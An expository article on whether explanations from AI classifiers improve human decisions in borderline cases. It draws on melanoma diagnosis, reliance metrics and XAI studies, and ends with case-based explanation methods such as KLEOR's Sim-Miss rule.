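# Human-interpretable explanations in borderline classification cases: do they improve human decisions?

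## Borderline cases, explanations and ways to measure help

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a model gave its answer. Much of the work is on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes such as benign and malignant. In medicine, lending, criminal justice and content moderation, a classifier often advises a person who makes the final decision, and the software may display an explanation beside its answer. Whether the explanation improves the decision matters most when the answer is in doubt. One view is that in such cases an explanation in terms people know from experience, such as visible features or similar past cases, helps more than details of what the algorithm computed.

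### From score to label

An image classifier can be trained to detect melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer and the subject of several experiments with doctors. The classifier turns a photograph of a mole into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the photograph more closely resembles the melanomas in the training data. The developers set a threshold, say 0.5, and the classifier labels moles that score above it "melanoma" and those that score below it "benign".

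Suppose a classifier scores one mole 0.52 and another 0.97, and labels both "melanoma". A doctor who sees only the labels won't know that the scores differ. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would change the first mole's label to "benign". Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. *Minimizing false negative rate in melanoma detection* (2021), for example, describes a classifier whose threshold lets it miss 10 percent of melanomas. If every possible photograph were a point in a space, the decision boundary would be where the classifier's label changes, and the photograph of the first mole would lie close to it.

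A score of 0.52 means a 52 percent chance of melanoma only if about 52 in 100 moles with that score turn out to be melanomas. Researchers call this property calibration. Deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments on people who decide with AI support.

### Three senses of "borderline"

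The 0.52 mole is borderline because its score is near the threshold. Borderline cases occur wherever a cutoff divides a continuous scale. For example, pathologists who examine lung cancers estimate the share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1, and the category they report changes at 1 and 50 percent. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) describes a system that flags slides near those cutoffs, gives the reason for the flag and leaves the choice of category to the pathologist.

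A case can also be borderline because competent people disagree about it, regardless of a model's score. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues had eight expert pathologists review slides of 792 lesions suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent. For 9.1 percent, no diagnosis had the support of at least five pathologists. They disagreed most about melanomas that had not yet become invasive, with all eight agreeing on only 10 of 73.

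Or the category itself may have no sharp edge. Pigmented lesions lie largely on a spectrum from benign to malignant, according to *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*. A scheme called MPATH-Dx cuts that spectrum into five classes, and pathologists reproduce each other's diagnoses best at the two ends. In the middle sit lesions such as the severely dysplastic nevus, a mole with marked abnormalities that is not a melanoma. Extra readers will not uncover a hidden line between "benign" and "malignant" there, because the two words do not draw one. Finer grades help somewhat. When sixteen specialists classified 48 lesions, as *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* recounts, their agreement under MPATH-Dx came to a weighted kappa of 0.70 to 0.72. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance would give, 1 is perfect.)

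Skin image datasets differ in whether they include borderline lesions. The images in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) include a group of indeterminate lesions. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018) describes a widely used benchmark from which most uncertain diagnoses were excluded and ambiguous classes deliberately left out. A classifier can still give a HAM10000 image a score of 0.52, but the lesion's category is unlikely to be vague.

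### Putting a number on disagreement

Researchers often measure disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p*ᵢ of the readers chooses label *i*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Shannon entropy can measure a panel's disagreement and a model's uncertainty on the same scale. If sixteen readers split 8 to 8 between "melanoma" and "benign", the entropy of their labels is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. A 12 to 4 split gives 0.81 bits, 15 to 1 gives about 0.34, and unanimity gives 0. If a classifier's score is treated as the share of votes for one label, a score of 0.52 gives almost exactly 1 bit and 0.97 gives about 0.19.

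With more than two labels, entropy also depends on how the minority votes are distributed. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) applies it to five answers from one model about the same image. A 3–2 split gives 0.97 bits and a 3–1–1 split gives 1.37, although the leading label has three votes in both cases. Entropy doesn't account for how far apart the labels are. A panel split between "benign" and "invasive melanoma" gets the same entropy as one split in the same proportions between neighbouring grades of abnormality, even though the second disagreement is much smaller.

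### How the senses come apart

Suppose the mole scored 0.52 is an ordinary one photographed in odd light, and sixteen dermatologists all call it benign. Their disagreement is then 0 bits, and only the score is borderline. The mole scored 0.97 might split the same dermatologists 8 to 8. A whole panel might agree that a third lesion is a severely dysplastic nevus, which is neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. Readers can also disagree about a blurred photograph even though a biopsy would settle the lesion's class.

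Image classifiers often agree with one another on images that divide people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight classifiers with human raters on two public collections, one of small photographs of objects and animals and one of facial expressions. All eight models gave the same answer while the humans disagreed on 50.4 percent of the object images and 33.5 percent of the faces. The models disagreed while the humans were unanimous on only 2.6 and 5.2 percent. The 50.4 percent exaggerates the contrast, since one dissenter among 51 raters was enough to count as disagreement, and the majority of the models was wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images. The correlations between a single model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes are better evidence. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, which is weak to moderate.

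Those networks were designs from 2016 to 2019, but a newer kind of model has a similar problem. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) prompted three low- and mid-priced general-purpose models to rate their confidence in a diagnosis from one to five. The ratings were too high and almost unrelated to the difficulty of the case.

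Images that models misclassify can also be difficult for specialists, partly because some are of poor quality. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues mixed 190 skin images that their neural networks consistently got wrong with 80 that every network got right. Six dermatologists then diagnosed all of them without seeing the correct labels. Their agreement with those labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on the images the networks got right to 0.08 on the others, and their agreement with one another fell from 0.456 to 0.275. The misclassified images are not necessarily borderline cases, though, because a network can be wrong with a score far from the threshold, such as 0.97.

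In some systems, borderline cases are by definition ones on which experts disagree. *Using Whole Slide Image Representations from Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a model trained to predict what share of pathologists would agree on melanoma. The study labelled a specimen malignant when the observed share passed a cutoff, so pathologists only partly agreed on specimens near that cutoff.

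How to interpret an experiment on "uncertain" cases depends on why the cases count as uncertain. If the researchers chose them by the model's score, the participants may have found many of them easy. If they chose them by human disagreement, the model's label may have been right nearly every time, which would make following it blindly a good strategy. If the category is vague, there may be no correct answer to score participants' decisions against.

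### Two families of explanation

Suppose the doctor wants to know why the software labelled the mole that scored 0.52 a melanoma. A human-aligned explanation might list an irregular border, uneven colour and a blue-white veil over the centre. The doctor can check each item on the mole, and border and colour are already part of the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution). A model-internal explanation of the same label might be a saliency map, which tints the lower left edge of the mole red because those pixels influenced the score most. The map shows the doctor which area influenced the score, but not whether the shape of the edge, its colour or a stray hair was responsible.

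Lai and colleagues list many other forms of explanation. Feature weights indicate how much each input contributed to the answer. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different answer. Natural-language rationales are reasons written in ordinary sentences by a model or by human experts.

Several forms of explanation fall between the two families, most clearly example-based explanations. Software usually finds "similar" past cases by measuring distance in the model's internal representation. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* contains pairs of benign and malignant lesions matched this way that also look alike to a person. Such an example is human-aligned if the doctor would also consider the two cases similar; otherwise, the doctor sees a mole with no visible connection to the one being diagnosed.

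An explanation can also be easy to check without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the answer. The classifier in *Minimizing false negative rate in melanoma detection* comes with separate indicators for an irregular border, asymmetric colour and a blue-white veil. A dermatologist can verify all of them by eye, but the displayed percentiles do not determine the verdict, so they are hints about the mole more than an explanation of the decision.

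### What studies measure

The most direct measure of help is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. When melanomas are rare, someone who calls every mole benign will have high accuracy, so some studies use balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across classes.

Accuracy can hide changes in how people use AI advice. Suppose an AI labels 100 moles, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. A doctor accepts 14 of the wrong labels, which is overreliance of 70 percent, and rejects 8 of the right ones, which is underreliance of 10 percent. The doctor makes 78 correct decisions. If an explanation then makes the doctor more sceptical of all the labels, the doctor might accept only 10 wrong labels but reject 12 right ones. Overreliance would fall to 50 percent, underreliance would rise to 15 percent, and the total would still be 78, so the explanation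 would look successful if only overreliance were measured.

Other measures concern people's experience more than their results: how long they take, how confident they are in their decisions, how much they trust the system and which explanation they prefer. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and warn that a person can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. Sixteen of the experiments reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. Twenty used lay people or crowdworkers.

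Twenty also used a two-step design, in which people decide alone, see the AI's advice and may then revise. Recording the first answer shows whether wrong advice changed it, which the simple count does not. Of the 14 wrong labels that the doctor accepted, suppose 9 matched a mistake the doctor had already made. The doctor then gave up a correct answer in only 5 of the 11 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Two measures introduced in 2023 separate these situations. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong (here 6 of 11 cases), and relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the advice is correct. Overreliance figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis also sorted common design choices by their effect on appropriate reliance,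 and they list both example-based and feature-based explanations under "no effect". This finding rests on a handful of studies, and the review did not separate borderline cases from clear ones.

### Why a label-only condition is needed

People who see an explanation almost always see the AI's label too, so if they do better than people working alone, the label may account for the whole improvement. To isolate the explanation's effect, a study needs a label-only condition, in which a group sees the same labels without explanations.

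In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues gave 300 crowdworkers 50 short profiles each. Half of the participants judged whether a person's income was high or low, and the other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Within each task, a third worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an if-then rule listing facts that were enough to determine the model's answer. These rules fall between the two families because they use familiar facts, such as age, to describe how the model behaves. The AI was right about 84 percent of the time on income and 69 percent on reoffending.

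On the income task, people shown the explanation were more accurate than people working alone (p < 0.001), but so were people shown only the label (p < 0.01). The two assisted groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, no group differed significantly from any other. Alufaisan and colleagues say that without the label-only group, they could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the explanation was what improved accuracy.

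The explanation did no better on the other measures. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the explanation did not make them better at telling the difference, nor did it meaningfully change their confidence or speed. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI support were more accurate than the AI whose predictions they saw, 10 in the label-only group and 4 in the explanation group. Self-reports would also have been misleading, because only 16 people said they had mainly used or followed the AI, yet people's accuracy closely tracked the AI's.

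The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small benefit. They also drew the profiles at random rather than selecting borderline cases, and left the comparison of human and AI errors near decision boundaries for later work.

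## The argument for explanations in human terms, and its premises

A doctor who sees only the label "melanoma" on the mole that scored 0.52 can trust it or ignore it. A list of visible features gives the doctor something to look for on the skin. The argument that such explanations help in borderline cases has four premises:

1. In borderline cases the AI's label is least reliable, and the person is undecided.
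2. An explanation improves the decision only if it lets the person tell right labels from wrong ones.
3. People can tell right labels from wrong ones only with information they can check.
4. People can check information only if it comes in terms they perceive or already know.

If all four premises are true, feature weights and other reports of a model's arithmetic can help the doctor only if they correspond to something the doctor can see or knows. But the premises don't guarantee that a human-aligned explanation will help, because each "only" states a necessary condition, which may not be sufficient.

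The opening premise joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. The doctor may find a mole with a score of 0.52 easy to classify, and the label may be reliable on a mole that experts disagree about. The argument applies best when the score is near the threshold and the doctor is also unsure.

### When overriding the AI pays

Some simple arithmetic, meant as an illustration and not as a finding, shows why the AI's reliability matters so much. Suppose there are two classes, so that rejecting one label means choosing the other. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on a group of cases, *d* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of its correct labels that the person wrongly rejects. (Overreliance is then 1 − *d*, and underreliance is *f*.) The person's accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, and the gain over always following the AI is

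(1 − *a*)*d* − *af*

The gain is positive only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Take a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of its correct labels (*f* = 0.1), so that *d*/*f* is 5:

| AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Gain over following the AI | *d*/*f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 70.8% | +18.8 points | 1.1 |
| 60% | 74.0% | +14.0 points | 1.5 |
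| 80% | 82.0% | +2.0 points | 4.0 |
| 97% | 88.8% | −8.2 points | 32.3 |

The same doctor improves on the AI in the uncertain cases and does worse than the AI in the clear ones. The two are equally accurate when the AI is right about 83 percent of the time. A doctor who rejects right and wrong labels equally often is less accurate than the AI whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

People catch some errors unaided, so the explanation accounts only for the part of the gain that comes from its changes to *d* and *f*. If the doctor would have caught 40 percent of the errors with the label alone, accuracy at *a* = 0.6 would have been 70 percent, and the explanation added 4 of the 14 points.

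An explanation can also lower both *d* and *f* by making the doctor trust the AI more. Suppose *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.05. The doctor's accuracy then falls by one percentage point in cases where the AI is 60 percent accurate, and rises by about four and a half points where the AI is 97 percent accurate. An experiment made up mostly of clear cases could therefore show a benefit from an explanation that does harm near the threshold.

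The table makes the argument look stronger than it is because it keeps *d* and *f* the same in every row. Cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, as Cino and colleagues found when they tested six dermatologists, so *d* probably falls and *f* probably rises as cases become more uncertain. The calculation also gives a missed melanoma no more weight than a false alarm.

### What it takes to check an answer

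Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their example is an AI that labels mazes as solvable or unsolvable. To check a bare label, a person would have to solve the maze. If the AI also draws a path to the exit, the person can confirm that the maze is solvable by tracing the path. If the path runs through a wall, the person still has to solve the maze, because another path might exist.

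Fok and Weld's standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The standard matters because explanations can raise accuracy without helping people tell right labels from wrong ones. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise the person's accuracy. Fok and Weld suspect this happened in a group of earlier studies, where explanations improved people's decisions but never beyond the accuracy of the AI alone. So the second premise holds if "improves" means doing better than the AI, but not if it means doing better than an unaided person.

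Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations failed to reach complementary performance. In three they reached it, but so did people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The other five were successes, and they are the only five in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They made that judgement after the results were known, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the successes used question-answering tasks and the fifth used the maze. All of these tasks have definite answers, unlike classifying a lesion in the middle of a spectrum.

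A person can understand an explanation and still be unable to verify the AI's answer from it. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can understand every highlighted word without learning that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A borderline mole is more like the film review. A doctor can confirm that its border is irregular without learning whether it is a melanoma, and its other features may suggest that it is benign.

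Fok and Weld call this failure "plausible but wrong". The opposite failure occurs when an AI is right for the wrong reason. A doctor who sees that the highlighted area is a stray hair may reject a correct label, and even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to diagnose the mole from scratch.

In a variation on the maze, the person must decide which of three exits is nearest. Seeing the path to the AI's chosen exit barely helps, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to every exit would help. By analogy, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses may need the evidence for both, not just for the one the AI picked.

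### Why an explanation needs human knowledge

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal reason for putting explanations in terms people know. It distinguishes three things a person might understand. The task decision boundary divides the true classes, such as real melanomas and benign moles. The model decision boundary divides the classes the model assigns. Model error is 1 where the model's label *m*(*x*) for an input *x* differs from the true class *t*(*x*), and 0 elsewhere, so the errors lie between the two boundaries. When the boundaries run close together, the errors lie close to the model's boundary, which is why a label is least reliable there.

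A doctor wants to know the true class, *t*(*x*), but software normally derives an explanation from the model, *m*. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove two results about such explanations. If people don't see the model's label, an explanation can help them predict it. If they do see the label, an explanation can't further improve their understanding of the true classes or the model's errors unless they bring relevant knowledge of their own. This is because nothing computed from the model adds information about the truth once the input and the model are given. The proof assumes that the label is already the best answer the model can give. It follows that complementary performance is impossible without human knowledge in any task where people don't already know the answers.

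Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If the software highlights "basketball" in an article labelled "sports", the alien learns that the model links this string of characters with that label, but nothing about whether the article is really about sports. Human readers can judge this because they know what basketball is.

People can use this kind of knowledge, which Chen and colleagues call intuition, to spot a model's error in two ways. They can judge relevance, meaning whether a feature the model used should matter. A stray hair, for example, has no bearing on whether a mole is malignant. They can also judge mechanism, meaning whether the feature affects the prediction in the right direction. A classifier that counted even colour as a sign of melanoma would have the direction wrong.

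Intuition can also mislead readers. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, because crowdworkers wrote the fakes about Chicago hotels and people inventing a stay tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. Readers who see "Chicago" highlighted may dismiss a correct label because the reason looks silly. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about errors to the explanation, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" weighs heavily. Showing the model's confidence would serve a similar purpose.

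They also ran an experiment with 242 crowdworkers, who judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. Every participant saw eight profiles, each with a label and the feature that had supposedly mattered more. For 106 of them, the screen called the features "A" and "B", so they could make little use of what they knew about income. This group agreed with the AI 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for those who saw the features' real names. Among participants who thought education mattered more than age and that income rises with both, agreement was 90.7 percent when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.6 percent when it contradicted them, with the same labels in both cases.

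The seven-point difference is the effect of the explanation's content. Agreement dropped much further, to 25 percent or less, when the label itself contradicted what these participants would have guessed. The profiles were difficult in a sense, since each paired a high value on one feature with a low value on the other. But Chen and colleagues invented the AI's answers, measured agreement rather than accuracy, and included no label-only condition. The experiment is evidence that people judge explanations by their own beliefs, but it doesn't show whether doing so improves their decisions.

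### What an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (June 2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory to test the argument more exactly. They treat an explanation as information and measure it by how much it improves decisions. Their starting point is an ideal agent that knows how all the available information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. Because software computes an explanation from the input and the model's label, an agent that could extract all the information in those two would gain nothing from the explanation, which they prove formally. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people miss something in the input.

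Guo and colleagues define three values. Let R(*V*) be the best average score the ideal agent could reach with information *V*.

- The theoretic value is R(input) − R(base rates only). It measures how much anyone could gain by examining the individual case, and it is the same for every explanation.
- The human-complementary value is R(input) − R(people's own decisions). It measures how much useful information in the input people have not already used.
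- The behavioural value is the difference between people's average scores with and without the explanation. When both groups see the label, this is the comparison with a label-only condition.

Guo and colleagues also calculate how much information an explanation carries by itself. In their worked example, a model predicts heart dysfunction from chest X-rays and someone must decide whether to do a biopsy. Explanations that showed similar past cases carried more information than those from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods of weighting features. But none of the explanations added much information to the human decisions. Those decisions were simulated by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, so no doctor saw an explanation.

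To apply the framework to real people, they re-analysed two earlier studies. In the first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowdworkers to spot fake reviews in the same Chicago collection. The AI was a simple linear classifier that was 87 percent accurate. People working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and seeing only the AI's label raised this to 61.9 percent. Accuracy was 69.7 percent with the label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and 72.5 percent with a heatmap that shaded the ten most heavily weighted words.

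Guo and colleagues estimated the behavioural value of the heatmap at 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13) and that of the similar reviews at 8 (4 to 11). A heatmap that shaded words at random had a value of 7 points (3 to 10). Random shading cannot help people find the AI's errors, so most of the benefit probably came from persuading them to follow a classifier that was much better than they were.

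The original figures support this reading. According to Lai and Tan, people who saw the real heatmap agreed with the AI 78.7 percent of the time. That rate and their accuracy imply that they caught about 26 percent of the AI's errors and rejected about 21 percent of its correct labels. The first percentage is about 1.3 times the second, but it would have to be more than 6.7 times the second for people to beat an AI with 87 percent accuracy.

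In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which makes the test stricter than if they had seen only the answer. The effects of four kinds of highlighting ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Highlighting words that experts had picked out, which is about as human-aligned as highlighting can be, had zero effect for both products. Guo and colleagues explain that most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. They argue that a pilot run without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result.

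Neither study selected borderline cases. Together they suggest that an explanation's value depends on what the person is missing, which a designer can't learn from the explanation alone.

Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must be verifiable. Information that people cannot check may still help if it prompts them to re-examine their own evidence. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about moles photographed in poor light doesn't tell the doctor whether a particular mole is malignant, and the doctor may be unable to confirm the warning. But it could prompt the doctor to examine the patient more closely. The third premise is therefore too strong, because people need something they can check, but it doesn't have to be in the explanation.

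### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

A list of familiar features may have little to do with how the model reached its label. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an imitation must be unfaithful in some cases, because a perfect one could replace the original. If it matches the original in 90 percent of cases, the user cannot tell which 10 percent it gets wrong. Mismatches are most likely near the decision boundary, where a small error flips the label.

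Even an imitation that matches a model's labels can misrepresent how the model produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could predict the model's output fairly well from race. An explanation based on that imitation would then wrongly attribute the model's predictions to race.

Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring such after-the-fact explanations in medicine. They warn, as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that these explanations will leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. The random heatmap shows that even an uninformative explanation can persuade people.

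Fok and Weld reply that faithfulness matters less than verifiability in a single decision. If the path through the maze is valid, it makes no difference whether the AI found its answer that way. This argument holds when checking the explanation settles the question. Confirming that a borderline mole has an irregular border does not settle the diagnosis, because the mole may still be benign. If software lists only the features that favour its own label, the list may mislead even when every feature is accurate. As one alternative, Fok and Weld describe presenting evidence for and against several answers without recommending one.

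The explanation must be faithful if the doctor hopes to catch the model using something irrelevant. If the model based its label on a stray hair, an unfaithful explanation that listed border and colour would hide the doctor's reason to doubt the label.

### A highlighted area does not give a reason

Saliency maps have a different weakness, which is that they can look alike for different labels. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other. Researchers often show only the map for the correct class, so readers can't notice the problem. Two nearly identical maps would not help a doctor who is torn between "melanoma" and "benign".

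This criticism favours explanations that name a feature over those that mark a location. But Rudin concludes that developers should stop adding explanations to opaque models and instead build models that people can follow directly, including ones that classify a case by comparing it with similar ones. Such a model could give reasons that are familiar to people and accurately reflect how it reached its result.

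### Signals that people cannot perceive

Restricting explanations to familiar terms could discard what makes an AI useful. Fake hotel reviews contain less detail about the hotel's layout and less sensory language, and classifiers can detect these differences even though people barely notice them. If an AI relies on patterns in a photograph that no dermatologist can see, there may be no accurate explanation in human terms. A doctor who insists on one may reject correct labels, which raises *f*.

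Rudin answers that a transparent model might also be able to capture a pattern strong enough to improve an opaque one. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences is equally accurate. That comparison uses tables of meaningful facts, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Chen and colleagues also respond that explanations can teach people new signals. Someone who learns why "Chicago" matters can look for it in the next review. This training might help with later cases, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to decide about an unfamiliar pattern today.

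### Validation as an alternative

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that existing explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They regard validation, or thorough testing of how well the model performs, as a more direct way to earn trust. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies to such criticism. It accepts some of the concerns but argues that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control over AI systems.

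A hospital could validate a classifier on borderline cases as well as overall, for example by checking how often the label is right for moles that score between 0.45 and 0.55. If it is right 55 percent of the time, doctors would know not to rely on the label in that range, but they would not know which labels were wrong. For that they would need information about the individual mole, which might come from an explanation, a second opinion or another test.

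Ghassemi and colleagues' demand for evidence also applies to explanations, and developers rarely meet it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found that studies using SHAP, LIME or interpretable models generally did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

### Cases the input cannot settle

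Sometimes the input doesn't determine the correct answer. Lai and Tan point out that a deceptive reviewer could copy a genuine hotel review word for word, and no explanation of the text could then distinguish the copy from the original. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, where one applicant later repays and the other defaults. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the theoretic value is close to zero for such cases, because even the ideal agent can do little better with the input than without it.

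Such cases also make reliance harder to measure. If the AI gives both loan applicants the same label, a bank officer who accepts it both times will be right once and wrong once, and the usual definition counts the wrong decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the officer's strategy. They define reliance as appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two, human or AI, is more likely to be right given what is known at the time.

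A photograph of a mole may likewise lack information that a biopsy would reveal. The best result of an explanation might then be that the doctor recognises this and does a biopsy. An experiment that allows only the answers "melanoma" and "benign" could not record that decision.

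## Which explanations people find convincing

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people which ones they like, understand or find convincing. The answers matter to anyone who wants people to use a system, but they measure liking or persuasion rather than the quality of people's decisions. An explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong label as well as a right one.

### Why a marginal precedent persuades

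Early work used the example of drink-driving, where the law sets the boundary between the classes. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) imagine a friend in a bar who tells you that you are too drunk to drive and, as evidence, describes someone recently convicted of drink-driving. The comparison might sway you if that person was the same sex and weight as you and had eaten and drunk the same amount. Exact matches are rare, so your friend will usually need to describe someone who was over the limit despite being less likely to be than you. That could be a person of your sex and weight who had eaten the same amount but drunk less, or a heavier person who had drunk the same amount.

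To convince you that you are over the alcohol limit, the most similar person on record who was over it may be much less persuasive than someone who drank less than you. If the most similar person drank slightly more than you, you can reply that the extra drink made the difference. You can't say that about someone who drank less. That person's case lies between yours and the decision boundary, and Cummins and Bridge call it "more marginal" than yours. To convince someone that you are under the limit, you would cite a person who passed the test despite being lighter or drinking more than you.

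Comparing a case with a precedent works only for people who know how each feature affects the classification. Almost everyone knows that drinking less makes a person less likely to be over the legal alcohol limit, but it is less obvious whether a mole that is larger but more symmetrical than the patient's is a stronger or weaker precedent for "melanoma". Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, point out that software may choose a precedent using expert knowledge that the user lacks, so the user can't see why it is relevant. One of the two methods they examine therefore also describes the effect of each difference between the cases, which it estimates with a small statistical model fitted around the case being classified.

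### Explanation utility and the Sim-Miss rule

The first method for finding marginal precedents was explanation-oriented retrieval, which Doyle and colleagues published in 2004. It considers only past cases with the label that the classifier has predicted for the new case *Q*, and gives each such case *X* a score:

utility(*X*) = Σ *w*ₐ *u*ₐ(*X*, *Q*) / Σ *w*ₐ

The sums run over the features *a*, such as weight and units of alcohol. The number *w*ₐ is the feature's importance, and *u*ₐ comes from a curve that an expert draws for that feature and label. When the label is "over the limit", the curve for alcohol is low if *X* drank more than *Q* and high if *X* drank less. It then falls gently as the gap between them widens, because a very different drinker makes a poor comparison. The method can be laborious because experts may have to draw *m* × *n* curves for *m* features and *n* labels.

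*Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) first described the method of the same name, KLEOR, which needs no curves. Its simplest version, a rule called Sim-Miss, uses only the classifier's existing similarity measure.

Suppose Maria weighs 70 kg and has drunk 8 units. The invented table below lists five earlier drinkers who match her in everything except alcohol and weight. Similarity on each feature is 1 minus the ratio of the difference to the feature's range, which is 10 units for alcohol and 50 kg for weight. Overall similarity is the average of the two feature similarities.

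| Drinker | Units | Weight | Breath test | Similarity to Maria | Similarity to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 70 kg | over | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Beth | 6 | 70 kg | over | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Eve | 10 | 60 kg | over | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cara | 4 | 75 kg | under | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Dana | 2 | 80 kg | under | 0.60 | 0.85 |

1. The classifier takes a vote among the three drinkers most similar to Maria. Anna, Beth and Eve were all over the limit, so it labels Maria "over".
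2. The rule finds the "nearest miss", the most similar drinker with the opposite label. This is Cara.
3. Among the drinkers who share Maria's label, the rule picks the one most similar to Cara. This is Beth.

The software can now show Maria that Beth, who weighed the same and drank two units less, was still over the limit. A nearest-neighbour system would have shown her Anna, who drank more than Maria.

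A stray "under" case among the "over" cases, on Maria's side of the boundary, would make a misleading nearest miss. Cummins and Bridge therefore accept a miss only if it is less similar than Maria to the nearest case with Maria's label. Cara qualifies because her similarity to Anna is 0.70 and Maria's is 0.95. Two stricter versions of KLEOR add conditions to ensure that the chosen precedent lies between the new case and the miss.

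The rule doesn't use Maria's true class. If a breath test later showed she was under the limit, the software would still have picked Beth, and Beth would have been just as convincing.

### What the drink-driving experiments measured

Doyle and colleagues had an expert compare marginal precedents with nearest neighbours. The expert preferred the marginal precedent in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the other comparison, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. This directly supports the idea, but the evidence comes from one person.

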